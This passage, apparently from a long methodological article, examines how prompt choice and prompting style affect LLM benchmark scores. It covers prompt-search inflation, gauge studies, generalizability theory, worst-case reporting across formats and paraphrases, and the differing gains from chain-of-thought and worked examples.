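Messing compares the simulation with a real case documented by Singh and colleagues in 2025. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the highest-scoring one. Messing estimates that 27 variants give roughly 40% more inflation than ten, though the factors in the table above imply about 30%. Some of Meta's variants may have been truly better than others, in which case part of the winner's lead was real.

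The same is true of prompts, which limits the objection. A 10-point gain from asking a model to reason may well reappear on new questions, and an evaluator measuring capability should count it, but a gain from a lucky match between a prompt and a particular set of questions will disappear. The spread of scores on one test includes both kinds of difference, so multiplying it by 1.54 can overstate the inflation. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids this inflation. In the example of ten equally good prompts, the winner would average 73.1% on the questions used to choose it and 70% on the new ones.

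Fresh questions don't make the prompt search fair if one model gets more trials than another. Supporters of tailored prompting can address this by standardizing the search procedure instead of the prompt. Every model would get the same optimizer, tuning questions and number of trials, and the evaluator would publish the tuned score next to the score under a common prompt. Aali and colleagues similarly want leaderboards to show results under several prompts, and warn that tuning could encourage gaming unless evaluators report how much searching they did. Their most expensive optimization run cost less than $10, so cost is a weak reason to skip this procedure on short questions. It is a more serious concern for agent tests, where METR gave the two models in its scaffold comparison budgets of 8 million and 16 million tokens.

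## The view that prompting style is measurement error to be averaged and reported

A published score usually comes from a single prompt, whether the evaluator used a fixed prompt or searched for the best one. Many other prompts would have been just as reasonable, and each would have given a somewhat different score. On this view, the published score is one draw from a range of possible scores, so evaluators should try several prompts and report the average and spread of the scores.

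Suppose a model scores 71, 74, 66, 73 and 69 with five templates, for a mean of 70.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Another laboratory tests a rival with a single template and gets 73. A change of wording could easily account for the rival's apparent lead of 2.4 points. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ordinary use, arguing that people phrase their requests in many ways and that benchmark results rarely capture how models respond to that variation.

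Adding questions doesn't remove the error caused by prompt wording and other test settings. Messing simulated tests in which the wording, the judge model and the temperature all affected the scores, then calculated 95% confidence intervals from the variation between questions alone. The intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 questions but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around an estimate that was still wrong by about the same amount. Messing gave the three effects similar sizes to make the pattern clear, so the percentages don't apply to any particular benchmark.

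### Estimating the range of scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argued for testing with many prompts in *State of What Art?* (2024), which compares models across paraphrases of the same instructions. They proposed different summary scores for different purposes, including the average for judging robustness and the maximum for a developer who will choose one good prompt. Testing every paraphrase in full is expensive, since 50 paraphrases of a 1,000-question test require 50,000 model calls.

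PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues published the same year, runs only a sample of the combinations of template and question. It fits a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the template and the question, then uses that model to predict the missing results. This gives an estimate of the whole distribution of scores across templates, including the median and the extremes. The team reported accurate estimates for 100 templates on MMLU with about as many model calls as testing two templates in full.

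In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts it takes to measure the mean and variance of a model's scores over all prompts with the same meaning. They call an evaluation reliable if each estimate has at least a 90% chance of falling within 0.01 of the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the number of prompts, they run a cheap reference model on 100 random variations and treat the resulting mean and variance as the true values. They then draw smaller sets from the 100 and find the smallest size at which 95% of the sets give an estimate within the margin. They need only that many prompts to evaluate the other models.

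The required number differed between models and benchmarks. However, Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that a small model can serve as the reference. The margin of 0.01 is sensible for the mean but too loose for the variance. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance on this scale is only 0.0025, so an estimate could be off by four times the true value and still fall within the margin.

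All three methods were designed for template changes. The gauge study from manufacturing can also be applied to style changes, and it separates a style's general effect from its effect on particular models.

### The gauge study step by step

For language models, a gauge study means testing m models under each of s styles, with r runs of each combination. The three-model example from the beginning has m = 3, s = 3 and r = 2. The analysis treats each score as a sum:

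score = overall mean + model effect + style effect + model-by-style effect + run error.

The evaluator first calculates MS_run, the mean square for runs, which is the average variance between runs of the same model under the same style. Two runs that differ by 2 points have a variance of 2, so MS_run = 2.

The model-by-style effect is what remains of a score after allowing for how good the model is and how much the style helps in general. Model B averages 65.3, and chain-of-thought scores are on average 13.6 points above the overall mean of 61.1. B should therefore score about 78.9 under chain-of-thought. It scores 84, which leaves a remainder of 5.1. The nine squared remainders in the example add up to 79.11, and their mean square is

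MS_interaction = r × (sum of squared remainders) / ((m − 1)(s − 1)) = 2 × 79.11 / 4 = 39.6.

The other two mean squares come from the averages for each style and each model:

MS_style = m × r × (variance of the style averages) = 6 × 144.93 = 869.6

MS_model = s × r × (variance of the model averages) = 6 × 94.37 = 566.2.

These mean squares still mix several kinds of variation. Even if no style were better than another in general, the style averages would differ a little because of run error and the model-by-style effect. The evaluator removes this contribution by subtraction and sets any negative result to zero:

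- repeatability = MS_run
- model-by-style = (MS_interaction − MS_run) / r
- style = (MS_style − MS_interaction) / (m × r)
- model = (MS_model − MS_interaction) / (s × r)

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | 2.0 | 0.8% |
| Model-by-style | 18.8 | 7.6% |
| Style | 138.3 | 56.0% |
| Model | 87.8 | 35.6% |

The measurement error is the sum of repeatability, style and model-by-style. It is 159 out of a total of 247, or about 64%, and almost all of it comes from the choice of style.

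### How many groups of models the test can separate

Engineers summarize a gauge study by estimating how many groups of parts the gauge can tell apart:

number of groups = 1.41 × (standard deviation of the parts / standard deviation of the error).

The factor 1.41 is the square root of 2, and engineers round the result down. With models as the parts, the example gives 1.41 × 9.37 / 12.61, or about 1.05, which rounds down to 1. By this measure, the test can't separate the models into even two groups.

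This result is too pessimistic if all the models face the same styles. Chain-of-thought raises scores by 13.6 points on average, and this average effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Only the model-by-style effect and the run error remain, with a combined variance of 20.8. The ratio rises to about 2.9, which rounds down to two groups.

The larger error still applies when readers compare scores from laboratories that used different prompting styles, or when they compare a single model's score with a threshold, such as a minimum of 60% for release. An experiment can therefore be precise enough to rank models but not to show whether one of them meets a standard.

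Guidelines that originated in the car industry usually require at least five groups. They also reject a gauge if the error exceeds 30% of the "study variation", comparing standard deviations rather than variances. In the example, the error is 80% of the study variation with the general effect of style included and 44% without it. The test meets neither requirement in either case.

These limits are conventions and were not calculated from the consequences of choosing the wrong model. Whether a study meets them also depends on which parts or models it includes. If model C's scores were all 30 points lower, the ratio for models tested under the same styles would rise from 2.9 to 8.3, and the error would fall to 17% of the study variation. The test would then pass easily, even though A and B would be as hard to tell apart as before. An evaluator choosing between two similar models should look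 instead at the standard error of the difference between them.

### Generalizability theory and the design study

Generalizability theory extends the gauge study to any number of sources of variation. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, in which a student's mark may depend on the examiner, the task and the day. In this method, an initial study estimates the variance from each source, and a design study then uses those estimates to predict the error of other possible tests.

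For one model tested on N questions with V templates and R runs of each combination, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

variance of the mean score = question / N + template / V + question-by-template / (N × V) + run / (N × V × R).

Each name on the right stands for the variance from that source. Adding questions reduces three of the four terms but leaves template / V unchanged, which is why the confidence intervals in Messing's simulation became worse as the test grew.

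In the three-model example, the standard error of a difference between two models is the square root of 2 × (18.8 / s + 2 / (s × r)). This error includes variation between styles and runs but not variation from the choice of questions.

| Styles | Runs per style | Standard error of the difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.6 |

Ten runs under one style barely reduce the error compared with one run, whereas one run under each of three styles cuts it by over 40%. Model A's average lead over B is 2.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so someone who treats the three styles as a random sample can't tell which model is better.

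*How many prompts, models, and runs?* finds a similar pattern in simulated grades for learners' writing. It measures reliability with a generalizability coefficient, which is the variance between learners divided by that variance plus the error that affects their ranking. With one prompt, one grading model and one run, the coefficient is 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four prompt wordings with one run each use fewer calls and raise it to 0.84. The five runs agree closely, so an evaluator who checked only repeatability would greatly overestimate the grades' reliability.

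The initial study can be fairly small. Messing recommends at least 30 questions, three templates and five runs, or 450 calls for one model at one temperature. In an experiment on rating political ideology, a small pilot ranked the sources of variation correctly when compared with the full experiment, but with one of the two scoring methods it underestimated the variance of the final score by about a quarter. A pilot is therefore more useful for deciding what to vary than for calculating exact error bars.

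The choice of questions raises the same issue as the choice of prompts. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions is inconclusive.

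The report separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example from two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions when solving word problems about tables. The pattern was reversed when they judged logical arguments. According to Messing, the NIST analysis doesn't include sensitivity to prompts. An evaluator would have to add the prompt template as another source of variation to learn how well a score holds for other wordings.

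### How much of the variation comes from prompts

Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how much wording contributes to the variance in results. Messing found that it usually contributed little. In one experiment, three judge models classified 141 replies from a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight runs. Disagreement between the judges about particular replies accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and wording for less than 5%. However, the experiment did not vary the wording of the questions put to the tested models.

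Messing's MMLU experiment is closer to ordinary benchmarking. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 each answered 200 questions in five wordings, again with three temperatures and eight runs. Question difficulty accounted for about 43% of the variance, differences in which questions each model could answer for 21%, and randomness in the replies for 20%. The general effect of wording accounted for only 0.5%.

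That figure seems negligible because it is a share of the variance in single right-or-wrong results, most of which comes from some questions being harder than others. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the variance of one result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Half a percent of this is 0.0008, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points in the final score. Differences in question difficulty would contribute about 1.9 points of error on a 200-question test, but only 0.2 on the full MMLU test of about 14,000 questions. A factor that explains 0.5% of the variance in single answers could therefore be the largest source of error in the benchmark score.

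Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute far more of the variation to prompts. They altered eight benchmarks in ways that kept the correct answers the same. The changes included typos, merged words, extra spaces, added personas, strings of quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and paraphrases. They divided the variance of right-or-wrong results into two parts:

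total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts.

The within-question part was roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The studies' results differ partly because Romanou and colleagues made harsher changes. Messing used paraphrases written by a language model, and warned that these might resemble one another more than paraphrases by different people would. In the Brittlebench results for multiple-choice tests, paraphrasing lowered the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2 points on average. The most harmful word-level change lowered them by 7 to 9 points, and padding the prompt with symbols lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 22 points. Paraphrasing had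 a larger effect on GPT-5, whose score fell by nearly 6 points with reasoning set to the minimum.

The studies also count different things as prompt variation. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two templates, getting questions 1 to 8 right with the first and questions 3 to 10 right with the second. It scores 80% both times, so Messing's figure for the general effect of wording would be zero. But four of the ten results differ between the templates, and Romanou and colleagues' formula would attribute 62.5% of the variance to the prompt. Messing's formula puts such changes in the question-by-template term, which isn't part of the 0.5%.

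Romanou and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so their within-question variation includes any randomness in the replies, and they call it an upper limit on the effect of the prompts. Messing considers the estimates of prompt sensitivity a lower limit because the paraphrases were so similar. The results are compatible because mild rewording may barely change the average score, while messier changes alter many individual answers and sometimes the average too.

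Neither figure estimates the effect of prompting style, because Messing kept the way of reasoning the same across wordings, and Romanou and colleagues asked for an answer letter in their main multiple-choice tests.

### Five ways of asking for reasoning

Dalla Pria and colleagues came closer to testing style in their study of bird flu questions, because they varied how they asked the models to reason. They used five framings, asking GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to think step by step, compare possible explanations, judge intuitively from past cases, analyze the mechanism, or update a prior belief with evidence.

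The study reported 0.932 for GPT-5's repeatability and 0.962 for its reproducibility across the framings, but a correction for averaging changes the picture. The scores are rescaled cosines, which measure how closely two numerical representations of meaning point in the same direction. A score of 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864 between single replies. If representations have equal length, averages of 30 replies from the same pool should have a cosine of about

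0.864 / (0.864 + 0.136 / 30) = 0.995,

or 0.997 on the study's scale. This is roughly what the reproducibility score would have been if the framing had made no difference and replies had varied as much as they did to the plain question. The actual score of 0.962 therefore suggests that the framings did change the content of the answers, though not by much. The same correction for Gemini 3 Flash gives an expected score of 0.999, against an actual score of 0.966.

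The framings also differed systematically. GPT-5's replies to the plain step-by-step framing resembled its other replies less than its replies to three of the other framings did. The differences were small, but they are evidence that even these five chain-of-thought prompts are not completely interchangeable.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) present the method in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They used five similar prompts designed for medical diagnosis on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. Each of three language models answered every question and case 100 times per prompt, producing 912,000 replies. Besides measuring how similar the replies were in meaning, the researchers compared how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next tokens under different prompts.

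Shyr and colleagues found no significant association between ChatGPT-4's reproducibility and the correctness of its diagnoses on the exam questions. The responses of Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, varied least in meaning on both sets of cases. A small spread across prompts is therefore not in itself a sign of quality, because a model can give the same wrong diagnosis every time. For benchmark scores, this is a reason to report the spread alongside the mean, never instead of it.

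### Random templates and fixed styles

The gauge calculation treats the three styles as a random sample from a larger population of styles, which makes style a random factor. Style would be a fixed factor if the evaluator wanted to know about those three styles specifically. Whether the average is meaningful depends on which kind of factor style is.

Templates can reasonably be treated as random, because an evaluator could easily have written either "Choose the correct option" or "Select the right answer", and nobody cares which. Messing treats wordings as random on the condition that none is systematically better and that all share the same task, output format and mode of reasoning. Switching from direct answering to chain-of-thought breaks this condition. Messing treats temperature as fixed because its settings are specific choices with no meaningful population to sample from, and the same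 argument applies to prompting styles. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly treats a rewording that changes what the test measures as a different instrument, not another version of the same prompt.

Averaging over named styles can produce a score that no user gets. Model A scores 60 and 64 under the two direct styles and 80 under chain-of-thought, so its average of 68 is 12 points below what a chain-of-thought user will get. The average also depends on which styles are included. If few-shot chain-of-thought were added and each model scored the same on it as on chain-of-thought, A's average lead over B would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.

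A weighted average is more useful when the weights match actual use. If a company uses both zero-shot direct answering, where A leads by 5 points, and chain-of-thought, where B leads by 4, A is the better choice as long as chain-of-thought accounts for less than about 56% of requests. But this requires knowing the mixture, and a company that can choose the style for every request would do better to compare the models in the style it chooses.

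Making style a fixed factor also changes what counts as error. B's unusually large gain from chain-of-thought, which was part of the error in the gauge study, becomes a finding about B. B's lead under chain-of-thought has a standard error of only 1.4 points from run-to-run variation, so the evaluator can say that B did better with that particular prompt. The same data can support this claim because it is narrower than a claim about styles in general.

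In the most defensible version of the averaging view, the evaluator tests several templates within each style and reports a separate mean and spread for direct answering and for chain-of-thought. The spread is worth reporting even when the model reasons first, because Romanou and colleagues found that typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought and by 2.38 points with it.

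Another reason not to average over styles is that there are too few of them to estimate the variance well. In the three-model example, the estimated style variance is 138, with an approximate 95% interval from 33 to about 5,700. The upper end is impossible, since scores between 0 and 100 can't have a variance above 2,500. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* has the same problem with four prompt wordings, where the estimated variance is 0.053 and the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996. It recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which an evaluator can easily write for one style. But there aren't six to ten common prompting styles to test, and with only three or four, reporting every score is just as easy as averaging.

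## The view that the worst result across prompting styles should be reported

An evaluator who publishes a separate score for each prompting style leaves readers to decide which to rely on. Supporters of worst-case reporting choose the lowest score, because people who use a model rarely know which prompt suits it. Cao, Cai and colleagues point out in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) that someone with one question and no answer key can't compare prompts the way a developer can with hundreds of questions whose answers are known.

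An average can also hide poor performance under one style. Suppose one model scores 85% and 84% under two styles and 41% under a third, while another scores 70% under all three. Both average 70%, but the first will often give wrong answers to anyone who uses the third style.

The most important argument for this view is that calling a model "reliable" or "safe" makes a claim about every reasonable way of asking, so frequent failure under one reasonable style refutes the claim, however high the average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users shouldn't have to discover "magic words" that make an agent work. In their example, an agent books the right flight when a customer asks to leave "Friday morning" but the wrong one when a customer writes "Friday AM". Testing can't prove that a model is reliable, though, because an untested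 prompt might do worse than any of the tested ones.

NIST's draft guidance mentions that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behavior. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, asks NIST to go further and recommend reporting worst-case outcomes alongside average performance. Its argument comes from safety engineering, where frequent harmless failures may be easier to accept than a rare catastrophe.

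### The worst style in a safety test

In a safety test, the worst style is the one that produces the most harmful or biased output, even if it has the highest score. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests under zero-shot direct answering, 3% under few-shot direct answering and 8% under chain-of-thought, the worst result is 8%. If the evaluator counts refusals instead, the scores are 98%, 97% and 92%, and the worst is the lowest. A program that always takes the minimum would report the model's best result when the evaluator measures compliance.

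Some bias scores are positive for bias toward a stereotype and negative for bias against it. The worst score is then the one farthest from zero, so −12 is worse than 8. Likewise, for dangerous capabilities, the highest score is the cautious one to report.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score. They worry that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

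### Five different quantities

"Worst-case performance" can refer to several quantities:

- the lowest score among the styles tested
- the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest
- the worst-case drop, which is the score under a reference style, named in advance, minus the lowest score
- the relative drop, which is the worst-case drop divided by the reference score
- the share of questions the model answers correctly under every style.

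They can rank two models differently. In an invented test of 100 questions, the reference style is zero-shot chain-of-thought.

| | Model D | Model E | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought (reference) | 80 | 50 | D |
| Few-shot direct | 70 | 60 | D |
| Zero-shot direct | 60 | 35 | D |
| Lowest score | 60 | 35 | D |
| Spread | 20 | 25 | D |
| Worst-case drop | 20 | 15 | E |
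| Relative drop | 25% | 30% | D |
| Right under every style | 25 | 30 | E |

D scores higher than E under every style, but E has the smaller worst-case drop. E's spread is larger than its drop because E does best under few-shot direct answering, which isn't the reference style. Dividing each drop by the reference score puts D ahead again, because D loses 20 of its 80 points (25%) and E loses 15 of its 50 (30%). E does better in the last row because D's mistakes fall on different questions under different styles, so D gets 75 questions wrong under at least one style, compared with 70 for E.

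Someone checking a model against a minimum standard needs the lowest score. The worst-case drop is more useful for judging how much a user loses by moving away from the recommended style. The share of questions the model answers correctly under every style is the strictest of the five measures, and suits a claim that the model will answer a given question correctly however people ask it.

### FormatSpread

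In an influential early study of the spread, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts (punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option numbering) and kept the solved examples and their order the same. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats a person might plausibly choose and excludes unnatural combinations.

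With ten random formats for each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The maximum, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points, about ten times the median, so it is a poor guide to a typical task. Some extreme cases also look more like broken measurements than poor performance. On a task that required distinguishing four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among four equally common labels would score 25%, so the format with colons was probably pushing the model toward wrong labels.

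Ten formats give only a rough idea of the extremes, but testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls. The team's search algorithm, FormatSpread, works within a smaller budget:

1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution for the format's true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and selects the format with the highest draw.
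3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution.
4. After spending half the budget, it begins selecting the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format, and reuses all the earlier results.

A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets an extreme draw and is tested again. This method is called Thompson sampling. With 51,200 calls, it estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value, while dividing the same number of calls equally among the formats came within 4 points.

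When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88. They scored GPT-3.5 on its generated text and LLaMA on option probabilities, so part of the difference between the two models could come from the scoring rule.

### The worst phrasing of each request

Cao and colleagues studied rewording instead of formatting. They took everyday requests from an existing benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked by hand that every paraphrase was fluent and kept the meaning. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tested model's reply with one GPT-4 Turbo had written. The score was the tested model's estimated chance of winning that comparison, with 50% meaning equal quality.

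Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18%. It scored 54.86% with the best phrasing of every request and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. The team picked the worst phrasing separately for each request and then averaged, so these aren't the scores of any single prompt. The 9.38% is therefore more like the last row of the table than the lowest score, and a user would have to be very unlucky to use the worst phrasing every time.

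The order of two models depended on which summary was used. Gemma-1.1-7b was ahead of Llama-2-70B-chat on the average (31.04% to 29.18%) and on the best phrasing, but slightly behind on the worst (8.73% to 9.38%), by a difference too small to mean much.

If evaluators could predict the worst phrasing, they could test it alone. Cao and colleagues tried several ways to predict it, and none worked well. The models almost never shared a worst phrasing, and even within the Llama family it was the same for only 2% of requests. How predictable a prompt's text was to a model had no consistent relationship with the model's score. A classifier trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations picked the better of two phrasings about half the time, which is no better than chance. Asking the models directly worked little better. Llama-2-70B-chat, the most successful, picked the best phrasing over the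 worst in 59% of cases.

Chance may explain part of this, because nothing could predict which of several equally good phrasings will score lowest. The worst score falls as evaluators try more set-ups, just as the best score rises. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst score fell from 13.95% with five phrasings to 9.38% with eleven, so an evaluator who reports a worst score should also report the number of phrasings.

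One remedy did raise the worst score. The team averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all the phrasings of a request, so the reply was the same whichever phrasing the user chose. Llama-2-70B-chat then scored 31.36%, slightly above its previous average. The method takes several times more computation, and it lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's average from 23.97% to 17.26%. A developer who aims only to raise the worst score may accept such a loss for the typical user.

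### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The worst template for a whole dataset may not be the worst for each question in it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, measures how much sensitivity an evaluator misses by comparing only whole-dataset scores:

missed share = 1 − (spread between templates) / (average over questions of the best result minus the worst).

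Suppose model D in the invented test answers 95 questions correctly under at least one style and 25 correctly under all three. The average gap per question is then 70 points. The model's spread is only 20 points, so the missed share is 1 − 20/70, or 71%.

Sadrieh trained four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using several training methods, and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 human-written templates. The missed share averaged 54%. Even the visible gap between the best and worst templates was large, ranging from 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. The main score measured text overlap with a reference answer, which penalizes correct answers in unexpected wording, so some of these gaps come from the scoring rule.

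The Princeton measure covers much stronger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as

min(accuracy on paraphrased tasks / accuracy on the original tasks, 1).

The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on simulated customer-service tasks, but several dropped markedly on GAIA, which involves web research and file handling. The researchers suggest that this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas slightly misreading a research question can send an agent down a different search path, where the error compounds.

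This measure is a relative average, so it can miss a bad worst case. If an agent scores 80% on the original tasks, 80% on four sets of paraphrases and 40% on the fifth, its average on paraphrases is 72% and its robustness is 0.90. The worst set alone would give 0.50. Because the measure is capped at 1, an agent that does better on paraphrases than on the original wording gets a perfect robustness score.

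The reliable@k measure from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) is more similar to the share of questions a model answers correctly under every style. The study used it to test 46 models on groups of "cousin prompts", which differ in small details, and found that models were often not reliable across a group.

Newer evidence suggests that larger models are steadier across prompting styles. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size they tested, and Cao and colleagues found slightly more variation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than in the 7-billion one. But Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models were less sensitive, as were models with instruction training and models given worked examples. They measured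 sensitivity inside the model, by splitting its preference for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words and checking how much these changed with the template. Most of the important contributions changed even when the final answer didn't, so the measure can't be converted into a drop in score.

All these studies vary wording or layout, so their figures aren't drops between prompting styles.

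### Which prompts should count

The worst result can come from a prompt that nobody would use, such as a question surrounded by strings of quotation marks. Supporters can answer this objection by restricting the prompts in advance, as Sclar and colleagues did when they considered only formats that a "non-adversarial user" might choose. The objection is weaker for prompting styles than for templates, because people commonly use both direct answering and chain-of-thought, with and without examples.

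The case against reporting the worst result is stronger when a company writes the prompt and its customers can't change it. Sclar and colleagues accept that one format that works well can be enough for someone building such a system. A claim that a model resists deliberate misuse needs a much wider list of prompts, since attackers will look for the worst one themselves.

A single bad template can also determine the result. Sadrieh found one that asked "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and expected the answer "other location". No model could infer that answer, so Sadrieh removed such templates before testing. On the sentence-completion dataset HellaSwag, a few of the remaining templates scored badly on nearly every question, and the missed share was only 15%. The worst score on HellaSwag probably reflects flaws in those templates more than the models' ability.

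Removing templates is risky, because an evaluator could also remove the ones that expose a real weakness. The decision should depend on whether a person could tell from the template what answer is expected, and the evaluator should make it before seeing any scores. Another safeguard is to test several templates within each style and compare the medians. If four direct-answering templates score 70%, 71%, 72% and 30%, and the chain-of-thought median is 78%, then the direct-answering median is 7.5 points below the chain-of-thought median, while the lowest template is 48 points below it. The median would be the wrong choice if many users wrote prompts like the fourth one.

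### Models that are poor under every style

A model that scores 30% under all three styles has no spread, no drop, and a perfect prompt robustness of 1 on the Princeton measure. Model D drops by 20 points, but its lowest score is twice as high. Weak models also can't drop as far. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, so a model with a reference score of 30% would rarely drop by much more than 5 points, whereas one at 80% could drop by 55.

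Sadrieh partly addresses this problem by measuring variation only on questions the model answers correctly under at least one template. Otherwise, questions it always gets wrong would count as evidence of stability. But a model that answers the same 30 questions correctly every time, and no others, still appears perfectly stable.

A report therefore has to give the drop, like the spread, alongside the score. *The Brittle Compass* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity in the analysis of Slovak media coverage of migration, does this in charts that show each model's spread as a bar and its score under each version of the prompt as a point.

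## How far scores move between direct answers, chain-of-thought and worked examples

On many tests of common sense, scores change little with prompting style, so the four views lead to nearly the same report and evaluators have little need to choose between them. In mathematics, though, written reasoning can raise a model's score by tens of points. The effect of worked examples is harder to predict, and they have lowered the scores of several models that reason well without them.

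### How written reasoning helps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it reasons in writing, it can record an intermediate result and use it in the next step, rather than having to work out the whole answer before writing any of it. Suppose a count of 48 people at an event overstates the true number by 20%. A model that first writes "48 is 120% of the true number" then only has to divide 48 by 1.2 to get 40. If it answers directly, it has to set up the division and carry it out together, and might subtract 20% of 48 instead.

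In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested which part of problem solving improves with chain-of-thought. They separated planning, which turns the question into equations or formal statements, from execution, which calculates the answer. For mathematics problems, the model first wrote a short Python program as its plan. In one version it then answered directly from the plan, in another it worked through the plan in writing, and in a third the computer ran the program.

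On many datasets, most of the gain over direct answering appeared only when the model worked through a plan rather than just having one. Running the plan as a program usually did better still. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly with calculating and keeping track of the results, and it should do little for a question that needs no calculation.

### What models take from worked examples

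Worked examples show a model what form its answer should take, and this may account for most of their benefit. When Kojima and colleagues placed solved common-sense questions before arithmetic ones, the examples helped considerably if both were multiple-choice, but much less if the two needed different types of answer.

Worked examples can raise a score by showing the model the expected answer format, and an evaluator can mistake this for better reasoning. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common evaluation code for GSM8K takes the last number in a reply, but models given no examples often put the answer in a typeset box. The code misjudged some of these replies, so few-shot chain-of-thought appeared to beat zero-shot. Even examples with "xxx" in place of the question and working raised the score, as long as they kept the phrase "So the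 answer is". When the team corrected the extraction, zero-shot chain-of-thought scored higher than few-shot.

Examples can also convey a task that the model wouldn't otherwise work out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to predict which item lay two steps to the right in a network of fruit names. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples, even though the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited replies to 16 tokens.

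Examples can also do harm. If most of them have the answer B, a model may favor B on the next question. Examples that contain only answers also make written reasoning less likely. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, and the measured effect of the examples changed sign depending on whether models were free to write at length.

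### Early results

Brown and colleagues popularized few-shot testing with GPT-3 in 2020, using examples that gave only the answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues added reasoning steps to the examples, a method known as few-shot chain-of-thought. Kojima and colleagues followed with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and found that, of the 16 templates they tried, only those that encouraged reasoning helped.

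The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting already varied among the models of early 2023. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, 2024) tested six of them on 198 questions about science, medicine and common sense. Scores ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for complete agreement with the answer key. GPT-4 rose from 0.71 with no special instruction to 0.83 with the best of nine reasoning prompts, though choosing the best prompt probably overstates the gain a little. Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model, went from 0.49 to 0.46 with "Let's think step by step", a difference that could easily be chance on so few questions.

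### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

Sprague and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how the effect of chain-of-thought varies by task. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks combined, it raised the average score from 56.1 to 56.8.

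The team also ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives the models' average zero-shot accuracy in percent. "Soft reasoning" covers questions that rely on common sense and language but take more than a simple inference.

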